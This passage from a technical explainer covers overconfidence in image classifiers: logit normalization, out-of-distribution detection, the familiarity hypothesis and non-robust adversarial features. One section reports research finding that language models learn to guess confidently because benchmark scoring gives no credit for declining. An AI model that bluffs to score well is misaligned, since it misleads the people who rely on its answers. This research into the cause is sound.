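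But the gap varied widely. It was below 3.9 for a tenth of the CIFAR-10 pictures. On CIFAR-100, the median was only 5.5, and 13.4% of pictures had a gap below 1. Growth during training generally raises confidence, but it doesn't make every answer near-certain.

Cross-entropy also does not discourage confidence on unfamiliar pictures. It is computed only on training pictures, each of which belongs to one of the listed classes, so it never rewards an even spread of probability. Two networks with the same training loss can therefore have very different confidence on house numbers. Adding a "none of these" class requires examples, and these cover only some of the unfamiliar pictures the network might be given. Nguyen and colleagues added their fooling pictures as an extra class, which helped on ImageNet but not on digits.

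### Taking size out of the loss

Wei and colleagues tested their explanation by changing the loss. Their method, logit normalization, divides the logits by their norm during training, multiplies the result by a constant and then applies cross-entropy. Scaling up all the logits together no longer reduces the loss, so the network can improve only by changing their relative sizes. For CIFAR-10 the constant was 25, which is large enough to allow near-certain probabilities during training, so the method does not simply cap confidence.

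At test time they applied the softmax to the logits without normalizing them. The average norm was now 1.48 for CIFAR-10 pictures and 0.49 for house numbers, a ratio of three to one. Training with cross-entropy had produced nearly equal norms. The false positive rate at 95% true positives dropped from 50.3% to 8.0% on house numbers, and from 49.5% to 15.7% on average across six unfamiliar collections. The CIFAR-100 network improved less, from 79.8% to 58.5%, and hardly at all on one collection of scenes, from 81.1% to 80.2%.

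A second experiment shows that making logits small is not enough to separate unfamiliar pictures from familiar ones. Wei and colleagues kept ordinary cross-entropy but added a penalty on the norm of the logits. The norms shrank to 1.90 for familiar pictures and 1.74 for house numbers, yet the average false positive rate rose to 57.6%. Shrinking all logits by a similar amount lowers confidence on everything, as temperature scaling does. Logit normalization worked because the logits shrank much more for unfamiliar pictures than for familiar ones. Removing the reward for large logits does not by itself explain that difference.

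The lower confidence is also a poor estimate of the chance of being right. On CIFAR-10 the network was right about 95% of the time, but its calibration error was 67% because it was far too cautious about familiar pictures. Temperature scaling cut the calibration error to 0.41%, slightly better than the 0.66% of a cross-entropy network after the same correction. So the evidence for logit normalization is mainly that it separates familiar from unfamiliar pictures.

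Later studies found drawbacks that the first had not. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, reported that logit normalization squeezes the features into a few dominant directions. Accuracy fell from 95.1% to 94.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.3% to 76.3% on CIFAR-100, whereas Wei and colleagues had found accuracy roughly unchanged.

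Ding and colleagues also compared near and far unfamiliar pictures on a network trained on the thousand ImageNet classes. The next table gives the average false positive rate. The last row shows their own extended method, which scales the logits by the average distance from the boundaries between classes instead of by the norm.

| Training loss | Far unfamiliar pictures | Near unfamiliar pictures |
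|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 51.5% | 65.7% |
| Logit normalization | 31.3% | 68.6% |
| Extended method | 27.7% | 64.5% |

Both changes to the loss greatly improved detection of pictures unlike anything in the training set, but they made little difference for pictures that resemble the known classes, where plain logit normalization made detection slightly worse. If unchecked logit growth were the main cause of confidence on pictures that resemble the known classes, removing the incentive for it should have helped. Those pictures may share real features with a known class, in which case large logits have some basis in the picture.

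Ambiguous training pictures can also make a network overconfident, even with logit normalization. According to *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024), fixing the size of the logits puts more pressure on their direction to match the label. The network learns to match the label closely even when the picture is unclear or the label is doubtful.

### Why language models guess

Language models also train on cross-entropy in pretraining, the first stage, when they learn to predict a large body of text. But Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this stage tends to produce calibrated models. If multiplying the probabilities of the likelier responses by some factor would lower the loss, training should make that adjustment, so no such correction remains at a minimum of the loss. They reproduce measurements showing that GPT-4's answers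 to multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

Language models probably differ from image classifiers here because they fit their training data less closely. Wei and colleagues' network was trained on the same 50,000 pictures 200 times, and once it classified nearly all of them correctly, extreme confidence was the best way to reduce the loss. A language model can't predict most of its training text with certainty, so excessive confidence keeps raising its loss.

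Calibrated models still produce falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues compare writing a valid response with the easier task of judging whether a given response is valid. They prove that

$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\;2\times\text{misjudgement rate}\;-\;\frac{|V|}{|E|}\;-\;\delta ,$$

where the misjudgement rate is how often the model's own probabilities, used as a test of validity, sort true and false responses wrongly. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous responses, and δ measures miscalibration. For birthdays the fraction is small, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A calibrated model that can't tell the right date from the wrong ones must therefore often produce a wrong one.

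The share of facts that appear only once in the training text indicates how many such cases to expect. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should give false answers for at least 20% of all birthday facts. The model may give each date a softmax probability near 1 in 365, then pick one and state it without expressing doubt, so the answer sounds confident even though its probability is low.

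Kalai and colleagues argue that later training often fails to teach models to answer "I don't know" because of how developers score the answers. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of getting a date right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and declining earns none, so guessing never scores lower than declining. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for declining, and the tenth gave partial credit.

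The argument shows which strategy is best under a scoring rule, but not how much of models' actual guessing the rule causes. Kalai and colleagues list other contributing causes, including unfamiliar prompts, errors in the training text, and models that are poorly suited to a task, such as counting letters.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 0.9, a mistake loses 9 points. Guessing at 30% confidence then has an expected score of −6 points, so the model should decline, while answering at 95% confidence has an expected score of half a point. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) calls tests with stated penalties "open rubric" evaluations and proposes adding open-rubric versions of tests that developers already use.

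Asking a language model about something that does not exist is the closest equivalent to showing an image classifier an object of no known class. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests language models on invented concepts, for which any factual description is wrong. The models behaved much as they did on real but rare concepts, so the two seem to pose the same problem for them.

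## Why confidence usually falls on unfamiliar inputs, and when it does not

In most of the measurements above, networks were less confident on average on unfamiliar pictures than on familiar ones, even though the ReLU theorem guarantees near-certainty for inputs scaled up far enough. The reasons for this drop also indicate how an unfamiliar picture must affect a network's features to get a confident answer.

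### Predictions drift towards a default

If a classifier had to give the same probabilities for every input, its best choice would be each class's share of the training labels. Kang and colleagues call this the optimal constant solution. For any loss L, it is the prediction f that gives the lowest average loss on the N training labels without using the input:

$$f^{*}=\arg\min_{f}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L(f,y_i)$$

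With ten equally common classes, this default gives each class 10%. Kang and colleagues proposed that predictions move towards the default as inputs become less familiar, and tested this on eight datasets. The image tests included distorted CIFAR-10 pictures, sketches of ImageNet classes, clip art of furniture shown to a network trained on product pictures, and new subtypes of known animals and objects. Other tests used skin images from another country, blurred faces, and product reviews by new customers. The tests changed the inputs but kept the same labels, so they don't cover objects outside the known classes.

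To measure unfamiliarity, Kang and colleagues trained a simple second classifier to tell test pictures from training pictures, using features from a network pretrained on ImageNet. The OOD score is the average probability this classifier gives that a test picture comes from the test set. It is 0.5 if the two sets look alike and 1 if the classifier can tell them apart perfectly. They warn that the score can mislead, because a test set containing only one kind of training picture would score high even though the network being tested should handle it well.

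For classifiers, they measured the distance from the default with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match:

$$D=\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_i\log\frac{p_i}{p_i^{*}}$$

Here p_i is the network's probability for class i and p*_i is the default's. With ten equally common classes and the remaining probability spread evenly, a confidence of 0.99 gives a distance of 2.22 from the default, and a confidence of 0.5 gives 0.51.

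The distance fell as the OOD score rose, for both image and text networks and for three training losses. The evidence from product reviews is weaker because Kang and colleagues kept only the new reviews that the network misclassified. Networks tend to be less confident in their mistakes, so this selection could have produced some of the trend.

Shrinking logits would explain the drift in classifiers on their own. But Kang and colleagues also trained networks that output an estimate and a standard deviation, where the cautious default is a large standard deviation. These networks predicted larger standard deviations on unfamiliar inputs, so their outputs did not simply shrink.

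The default prediction can itself be confident. If 95% of the scans in a training set are healthy, the default is "healthy" with 95% confidence, and a network that moves towards it on an unfamiliar scan can be confidently wrong. Kang and colleagues also showed that the training task can make the default safer. They trained networks to predict a reward of 1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the default predicted reward for choosing any class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so abstaining has a higher predicted reward. These networks abstained more often as inputs became less familiar, while ordinary classifiers almost never abstained.

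### How the input loses its influence

A layer's activations (the numbers it passes on) depend on the input, but its biases (the constants it adds) do not. Kang and colleagues found that the weights respond strongly to only a few combinations of activations, and that training pictures mostly produce those combinations. When they rotated digits or added noise to photographs, the activations matched those combinations less well.

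Suppose a layer responds only to the first of two activations. It outputs 3 when the activations are 3 and 1, but 1 when they are 1 and 3, although both pairs have the same overall size. In a deep network, these reductions in signal build up from layer to layer until the biases largely determine the output. When Kang and colleagues set the signal in a late layer to zero, the biases alone gave an output close to the default.

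They found the same pattern in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and in smaller networks with and without normalization layers, which rescale activations to a standard size. *Exactness at Inference* lists normalization as one reason networks settle on a constant output instead of producing ever larger ones. It may contribute, but it isn't necessary, since networks without it show the same pattern.

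Kang and colleagues also proved that as simplified two-class ReLU networks get deeper and wider, training pushes each layer towards responding to a single combination of activations. An input that lacks this combination at even one layer gets a small output. They expect, but didn't prove, that unfamiliar inputs lack this combination, because training never adjusted the weights to such inputs.

Other measurements of feature norm, the overall size of the activations, only partly agree. Ding and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with two final features so they could plot them, and both features were close to zero for pictures of house numbers. But *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) found CIFAR-10 networks in which unfamiliar pictures produced small norms in the second-to-last block of layers and large norms in the last block. A late layer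 can therefore amplify a signal that was weak earlier.

### Two cases in which activations grew

Kang and colleagues report two exceptions to the drift. In the first, they applied adversarial perturbations to handwritten digits. The altered digits had a higher OOD score than ordinary ones, but the network's predictions for them were further from the default, and its activations were larger in every layer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the search for a harmful change aligns the activations more closely with the weights.

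*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) measured the same effect on 14 networks. When the attack could change each pixel by up to 2 of 255 brightness levels, softmax confidence separated clean from attacked pictures with an AUROC of 0.370. At 8 levels the AUROC was 0.023, which means a randomly chosen attacked picture got higher confidence than a randomly chosen clean one about 98% of the time.

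The other exception involved no attack, so it is closer to ordinary unfamiliar inputs than the altered digits are. Kang and colleagues trained a network to estimate people's ages from photographs of their faces. Blurring the photographs reduced the activations and moved the predictions towards the default, as expected. But impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, increased the activations and raised the predicted ages. Kang and colleagues are unsure why, but suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, the noise strongly activated a familiar feature on a face that had no wrinkles.

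### Missing familiar features

Dietterich and Guyer (2022) reached a similar view in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, which studies objects from classes the network was not trained on. They argue that classifiers flag such objects because familiar features are missing, not because the network detects something new. A network trained on cats, dogs and horses would give a bicycle low logits because it has no fur or ears, and the network would not need a feature for wheels to do this.

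Their most direct evidence is that pictures of new classes activated fewer features than pictures of known ones. They also tested three predictions:

- The largest logit should detect new classes better than the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a picture's features lie from the class averages and doesn't select the features relevant to each class. With six CIFAR-10 classes known and four new, the AUROC was 0.883 for the logit and 0.597 for the distance.
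- Hiding a known object should make it look new. Blurring the known objects in a set of photographs cut the AUROC from 0.671 to 0.540.
- Training on additional classes should create more informative features. Adding 80 classes to the ten known ones raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886.

The blurring test can't show whether confidence falls because familiar features are missing or because the network detects novelty, since blur removes those features and also makes a picture look unusual. The gain from additional classes is also ambiguous, because it might come from better features in general.

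In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) propose that the final layer discards some evidence of novelty because its small weights suppress features that could reveal an unknown class but don't help separate the known ones. Their detector worked best when it used the features from both before and after this weighting. The familiarity hypothesis may therefore describe the logits better than it describes everything inside the network.

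Familiarity depends on an input's features, not on whether its class is known. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) tested networks trained on handwritten digits and found that characters from other alphabets were harder to detect as unfamiliar than noise was. In *The Effect of Covariate Shift and Network Training on Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), Mariani, Klomp and colleagues divided images from other datasets into those that shared a class with CIFAR-10 and those that didn't. Training methods that made one group easier to detect usually made the other easier too. They concluded that detection relies on differences in image features and is largely unaffected by class. The correlation alone is weak support for this, since a better network could improve on both groups for separate reasons.

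Dietterich and Guyer also expected the mechanism to fail in a common situation, when a photograph contains a known object next to a new one. The known object would activate its usual features, and the new one would go undetected.

### Why two-dimensional drawings mislead

Textbook-style drawings of overconfidence show a few clusters of points on a plane, with confidence rising with distance from the boundaries between them. Pearce and colleagues give two reasons why these drawings are a poor guide to image classifiers. First, a network with only two input numbers has almost nothing to extract features from. Second, many of the distant points are just scaled-up training examples, and an image can't be scaled up indefinitely because pixel values have an upper limit.

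They describe confidence in a deep network with a simplified formula. Let ‖z‖ be the norm of the final features, and let c be the cosine of the angle between those features and the weights of the best-matching class. The cosine is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. If the class weights have equal length and point in evenly spread directions, and the features match all the other classes equally badly, the confidence is

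$$p_{\max}=\frac{1}{1+(K-1)\,e^{-\lVert z\rVert\left(c+\frac{1}{K-1}\right)}}$$

With ten classes, a norm of 10 and a cosine of 0.9, the confidence is 0.9996. Halving the norm lowers it to 0.946, and reducing the cosine to 0.3 instead lowers it to 0.871. Making both changes lowers it to 0.465. Unfamiliar pictures usually have a smaller norm, a lower cosine or both.

Networks separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs better when their class weights are evenly spread. Pearce and colleagues trained digit networks with the final weights fixed in various arrangements and tested them on pictures of clothing. All the networks classified over 99% of digits correctly, but the AUROC for telling digits from clothing was 0.99 with evenly spread weights and between 0.70 and 0.74 with three poorer arrangements. Ordinary training produced a nearly even spread on its own.

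Confidence can fall on one unfamiliar picture and stay high on another. A network trained on three kinds of clothing gave one handwritten digit a confidence of 0.595, with a norm of 2.8 and a cosine of 0.06. It gave another digit a confidence that rounds to 1, with a norm of 5.8 and a cosine of 0.56. The second digit's norm and cosine are within the range of the clothing examples that Pearce and colleagues show, so neither value can be used to identify the digit as unfamiliar.

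In another experiment, they ran more than 100 million random black-and-white patterns of 9 × 9 pixels through a digit network. The patterns it classified most confidently were noisy but contained recognisable parts of digits. This suggests that confident answers to noise can depend on features that people can see. But the sample covered only about one in every 18 quadrillion possible patterns, and the pictures were too coarse to contain much fine texture.

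Pearce and colleagues investigated why confidence fails to separate familiar from unfamiliar pictures. They compared how well unfamiliar pictures could be detected by softmax uncertainty and by a model of where the training pictures' final features lie. If the feature model did better, they attributed the difference to extrapolation, meaning that the features were unusual but still produced high confidence. They attributed the remaining errors to feature overlap, where familiar and unfamiliar pictures produce the same final features. The table shows how many percentage points of AUROC each cause accounts for.

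| Network trained on | Extrapolation | Feature overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Clothing | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| House numbers | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Average | 4.2 | 7.4 |

Overlap was the larger cause for the three collections of colour photographs, while extrapolation was the larger cause for the two simpler collections. The overlap figures are upper estimates because they include any weakness in the model of the features. Overlap almost disappeared in networks pretrained on ImageNet, but that test was easy because the collections, which included satellite pictures, pets and flowers, were so different from each other.

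### Which familiar features cause the errors

If these accounts are right and the network's default answer has low confidence, an unfamiliar input gets a confident answer only if it activates features the network uses for a known class. It would still be unclear what those features respond to.

New classes that closely resemble known ones tend to get confident wrong labels, which *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls the "familiarity trap". Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes barely better than chance (AUROC 0.537). Training on those three classes had not required features that distinguish dogs from cats.

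Close resemblance can't explain every case. Li and colleagues found that ImageNet networks were as confident about pictures of striped textures as about ordinary ImageNet photographs. People can see stripes, and stripes may help identify zebras or certain fabrics, but a person wouldn't accept stripes alone as enough evidence for either.

Recent studies look for the responsible features with sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that re-express activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one picture. *Sparsity as a Key* (2026) examined plant and animal photographs that a Vision Transformer labelled "plant pot". The photographs strongly activated the main features of that class and barely activated those of "rosehip". This fits the familiarity account, but we would expect this result under almost any explanation, because the network computes its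 answer from the same activations. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) found that familiar and unfamiliar pictures activate distinct sets of sparse features. These findings can both be true if an unfamiliar picture activates some of a class's usual features along with others that rarely accompany them.

Shin and Kim's detector checks for this kind of mismatch. Softmax confidence is a single number, so most small changes in a network's features barely affect it. In one Vision Transformer, small changes along 767 of 768 independent directions leave it almost unchanged. Shin and Kim therefore remove the 512 directions in which training pictures vary most before comparing a picture with its predicted class.

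Used alone, distances to the predicted class gave an AUROC 5.6 percentage points higher than distances to the training set as a whole. Combining the distances with softmax confidence shrank that advantage to about 0.2 points, so confidence already contained most of the information about how well an input fits the predicted class. *ShiftGuard* (2026) also found that adding a feature distance to confidence did not help find errors.

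Shin and Kim's full method raised the average AUROC across 77 kinds of changed ImageNet pictures from 0.832 to 0.841 on the network with the weakest confidence ranking, and by less than 0.001 on the Vision Transformer. They acknowledge that it can't detect an error on a picture whose features are typical of the wrong class. The gains could be small because many confident errors are of this kind, or because the detector misses signs of error that are there.

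A network's internal features can reveal failures that its confidence misses. *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* (2026) tested a model that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from photographs. The study divided pairs of photographs into four groups by the model's confidence. Within each group, confidence distinguished failures from successes about as well as chance, with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.64. A probe, a small model trained to predict failures from internal features, scored between 0.82 and 0.92. Probes learn from examples of failure, whereas Shin and Kim's detector uses only familiar data. The result may not carry over from scene reconstruction to classifiers.

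*When Confidence Lacks Concepts* (2026) presents the cases that are hardest to explain if confidence depends on finding familiar patterns. It used a sparse autoencoder to find the visual patterns behind a medical classifier's predictions, and a clinical expert described them. The classifier confidently labelled some unfamiliar images even though they barely activated the patterns for the class it chose, and the expert confirmed that they lacked the usual clinical signs. The researchers selected images with this combination, so the examples don't show how common it is. The confidence may have come from recognisable features that the autoencoder missed, from a default that favoured that class, or from patterns that predict the diagnosis but that the expert could not see.

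## The hypothesis that classifiers rely on predictive patterns people cannot see

A classifier that confidently diagnoses an image with none of the usual clinical signs may be using a predictive pattern that people do not notice. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that such patterns explain adversarial examples. Training rewards accuracy alone, so a network will use anything in the picture that predicts the label, whether or not it makes sense to people. The paper's experiments concern small computed changes to familiar pictures, so applying the idea to ordinary unfamiliar pictures requires a further argument.

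### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues give their definitions for two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is any function that turns a picture x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. For some ρ > 0, it is ρ-useful if it agrees with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\bigl[\,y\cdot f(x)\,\bigr]\;\ge\;\rho$$

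A feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if it still agrees with the label after the most harmful permitted change:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\,\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Bigr]\;\ge\;\gamma$$

Here Δ(x) is the set of permitted changes to the picture, and "inf" means the lowest value any of them can produce. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition with ρ clearly above zero but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0.

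Suppose a program tells cats (+1) from dogs (−1) by two measurements. Ear shape averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. A fine texture in the fur averages +0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If both follow bell curves, ear shape alone gives the right answer for 84% of pictures and texture alone for 98%. After scaling, their usefulness is 0.71 and 0.89. If either measurement can be changed by up to 0.2, ear shape is still useful, at 0.57, but texture drops to −0.89 and points to the wrong class. Texture is therefore a non-robust feature, even though it is the better one on ordinary pictures.

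Texture would also dominate the program's confidence. The best way to combine two independent measurements is to weight each by its class average divided by its variance. With these weights, a typical cat's ears add 2 to the gap between the logits, and its texture adds 8. Ears alone would justify a confidence of 0.88, and texture alone 0.9997.

Ilyas and colleagues analyse two bell-shaped classes like these mathematically. In their model, adversarial training leaves the learned class averages unchanged but inflates the learned variances. The network then gives the faint measurement less weight because it treats it as noisier than it is, which can reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures.

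The formal definition also covers features that nobody would call hidden patterns. For example, a feature could be the sum of ear shape and a useless, easily changed measurement. Small changes to the input can reverse this sum, even though all of its predictive power comes from the ears. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that such features could not have produced the results of their relabelling experiment, described below.

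### Fragile patterns and invisible patterns

Whether a feature is non-robust depends on which changes are permitted. With a limit of 1.5 instead of 0.2, a cat's ear shape would also be non-robust, even though people can see it. In their main CIFAR-10 experiments, Ilyas and colleagues permitted changes with a total size of up to 0.5, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture, a change of 0.5 alters each number by about 2.3 of 255 brightness levels.

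Whether a pattern is imperceptible depends on who is looking and how closely. Some patterns are hard to see but survive small changes to the picture. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) separated ImageNet pictures into spatial frequencies, which range from broad gradations of brightness to fine detail. For each class, they searched for a set of about 5% of the frequencies that was enough for a network to recognise it. Most of these "frequency shortcuts" correspond to textures, but they are hard to find by looking at the pictures. One ResNet recognised 66% of ordinary pictures of window screens, and 94% after a filter removed all but that class's frequencies.

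Wang and colleagues then attacked the pictures, changing each pixel by up to 4 of 255 brightness levels. The networks did better on classes with frequency shortcuts than on the others. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the shortcuts withstand adversarial noise, but the comparison is imperfect because the networks usually did better on those classes even without an attack. Still, evidence about non-robust features is only indirect evidence about imperceptible ones.

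### Removing non-robust features from the training pictures

In their first experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built a "robustified" version of CIFAR-10, meant to keep only robust features. They treated the final features of an adversarially trained network as the robust ones. For each training picture, they picked another picture at random, adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps until the network's features for it closely matched those of the training picture, and gave the result the training picture's label. Because the starting picture was random, anything the adjustment left unchanged was unrelated to the label.

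They then trained a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way. As a control, they repeated the procedure with the features of an ordinary network. The table shows accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test pictures, both unaltered and under attacks of two sizes.

| Training method and pictures | Unaltered | Attack of size 0.25 | Attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
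| Adversarial training, original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training, robustified pictures | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training, control pictures | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the pictures raised accuracy under the weaker attack from 4.5% to 48.2%, so vulnerability depends partly on the data and not just on the training method. Networks of other designs gave the same results, so the improvement did not come from copying one network's weights into the pictures.

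Training on the robustified pictures still produced much less robustness than adversarial training. One reason is that the robustness carried over only partly to real pictures. For one robustified set, accuracy under the weaker attack was 77.3% on the training pictures, 62.5% on new pictures made the same way and 48.3% on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures.

### Training on pictures that look mislabelled

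The second experiment tests whether non-robust features are enough to classify ordinary pictures. It has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on correctly labelled pictures.
2. Choose a target class for each picture and compute a small change that makes the network assign the picture to that class.
3. Label the altered picture with the target class, although to people it looks almost identical to the original.
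4. Train a new network on the relabelled pictures only, then test it on untouched pictures with their correct labels.

Ilyas and colleagues chose the targets in two ways. With random targets, an image of a dog can get any label, so the visible dog gives no information about the label. With fixed targets, every class takes the label of the next class on the list, so every dog is labeled a frog. A network can then learn the training labels perfectly from what people see, but a network that did so would call real dogs frogs in the test.

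They also ran the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts ImageNet's pictures of certain animals into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect. The table gives accuracy on the untouched test pictures.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

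Random guessing would get 10% on CIFAR-10. The 43.7% with fixed targets is the more surprising result, since a network that used only the visible content would predict the next class on the list and score close to zero. The network did this for 16.2% of test pictures, so it had learned something from the visible content too, but its predictions followed the non-robust features more often.

The Restricted ImageNet figures need a different baseline. Dogs make up 118 of its 203 original classes, so always answering "dog" would score about 58% if every class contributes equally to the test. That makes 64.4% look less impressive, but neither relabelled set had mostly "dog" labels, so neither would have taught a network to favour that answer.

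In a control on CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network guided the changes. Small changes can't easily reverse the features of such a network, so the altered pictures should contain little information about the target. Accuracy fell to 25.2% with random targets and 5.8% with fixed targets. With fixed targets, the new network chose the class listed after the correct one for 65.5% of test pictures, so it had mostly learned from what people can see.

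The 25.2% is still above chance. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) attributes part of the accuracy with random targets to faint robust cues in the altered pictures.

An adversarial example computed for one network often fools others, and under this hypothesis that may be because they have all learned the same non-robust features. To check this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on fixed-target pictures made with a ResNet-50. The designs that scored higher on the real test pictures were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

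Later work has repeated the basic result. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) found that networks trained on apparently mislabelled pictures did well on the original task, though it distinguishes adversarial examples that use non-robust features from those that do not. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) ran the random-target version on five collections of medical images. Accuracy was 59.2% on tissue slides, where chance was 11%, and 81.6% on a two-class pneumonia task, so medical images also contain predictive patterns that survive this relabelling.

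These experiments show that non-robust features can produce correct answers on familiar kinds of pictures. They did not measure confidence, and only one used pictures from another source. Ilyas and colleagues tested their relabelled CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of the same ten classes. Accuracy was 55% with random targets and 44% with fixed ones, so the patterns were still predictive after a mild change of source.

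### From computed changes to unfamiliar pictures

In the cat-and-dog example, a photograph of a rug could have a texture value of 0.1 by coincidence. The program would then label it "cat" with a confidence of 0.9997, even with an ear measurement of 0. In this way, a pattern people cannot see could cause a confident error on an ordinary picture.

The coincidence may be unlikely, however. A fine texture measurement adds up small contributions from many parts of the picture. An adversarial attack searches for changes that make all of these contributions push in the same direction, but an ordinary photograph is not the result of such a search.

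Suppose a two-class network adds up 10,000 weak inputs, each with a weight of 0.01, and an unfamiliar picture shifts each of them by 0.05 from the point where the network is undecided. If all the shifts push towards the same class, the logit gap moves by

$$10{,}000\times 0.01\times 0.05 = 5,$$

which gives a confidence of 0.993. If each shift is equally likely to push either way, most of them cancel. The typical movement grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

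$$\sqrt{10{,}000}\times 0.01\times 0.05 = 0.05.$$

The confidence is then 0.51, barely better than a coin toss. Chance would almost never produce even a gap of 0.5, which is ten standard deviations from zero. But partial agreement among the shifts is enough to produce high confidence. If 70% of them push one way and 30% the other, the gap is 2 and the confidence is 0.88. With an 80–20 split, the gap is 3 and the confidence is 0.95.

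Goodfellow and colleagues argued that training on random noise is a poor substitute for training on adversarial changes, because random noise has an expected effect of zero on a weighted sum. When they trained a digit-recognition network on pictures with random changes to each pixel, it still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial examples, compared with 89.4% after ordinary training.

The hypothesis therefore explains confident errors on unfamiliar pictures only if those pictures contain the patterns and many weak inputs favour the same class at once. Otherwise, the contributions cancel and confidence stays low. This fits Kang and colleagues' observation that predictions become more cautious on most unfamiliar inputs.

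Shifts with random signs cancel less in a network with ReLUs. If the network applies a ReLU to each of the 10,000 inputs before adding them up, the negative shifts become zero and the 5,000 positive ones remain. The gap is then 2.5 and the confidence 0.92. Such a network responds to how grainy a picture is and not to the exact arrangement of the grain, so a pattern can be coherent in its overall statistics without matching a template pixel by pixel.

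Some old measurements on noise are consistent with this. Goodfellow and colleagues gave a digit network 10,000 images of random noise. It assigned a probability above 0.5 to some digit for 98.35% of them, and its confidence on those averaged 92.8%. It called 45.3% of these images a 5 and none of them an 8. When a CIFAR-10 network made confident errors on noise, it chose "frog" 49.7% of the time and never "airplane", "horse" or "truck". The networks favoured a few classes, which suggests that they responded to something all the noise images had in common.

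The common property doesn't have to be a predictive pattern from the training data. The noise had a standard deviation of 1 in every pixel, so many values were outside the valid range for a picture. Random shifts that large can raise confidence even when they don't all push toward the same answer. In the worked example, shifts of 1 with random signs would typically move the gap by 1, giving a confidence of 0.73. A simple model with no hidden layers also gave confident answers to 59.8% of the noise images, with an average confidence of 70.8%.

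### Why unfamiliar pictures might contain the patterns

One reason to expect coherence is that animals, fabrics and plants of different kinds can have similar textures. Wang and colleagues found that frequency shortcuts helped networks on new photographs and distorted pictures, which preserve most of the texture. The shortcuts gave little or no advantage on sketches, and the classes with shortcuts did worse than the others on paintings, cartoons and toys.

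They also took a network trained on ten ImageNet classes and tested it on pictures from related classes it hadn't been trained on. It labelled 27% of tabby cats "Siamese cat", the closest of its ten classes. When they filtered the pictures to keep only the frequencies the network relied on for Siamese cats, the share rose to 89%. The tabby pictures may therefore contain the pattern the network uses to identify Siamese cats, but other parts of the picture normally outweigh it. However, the network might label almost any picture filtered this way "Siamese cat", and the result for tabbies alone can't rule that out.

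*What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023) found that frequency shortcuts can transfer to another dataset and make a network seem to generalise better than it does. If a new picture belongs to none of the classes the network was trained on, a shortcut that transfers to it would produce a wrong label.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that non-robust features respond to small patterns that usually occur together with larger, visible ones. If so, an unfamiliar picture with a familiar-looking patch of fur would also contain the small patterns that accompany fur, in roughly the right arrangement. It would then be hard to tell whether the visible fur or the small patterns had raised the classifier's confidence.

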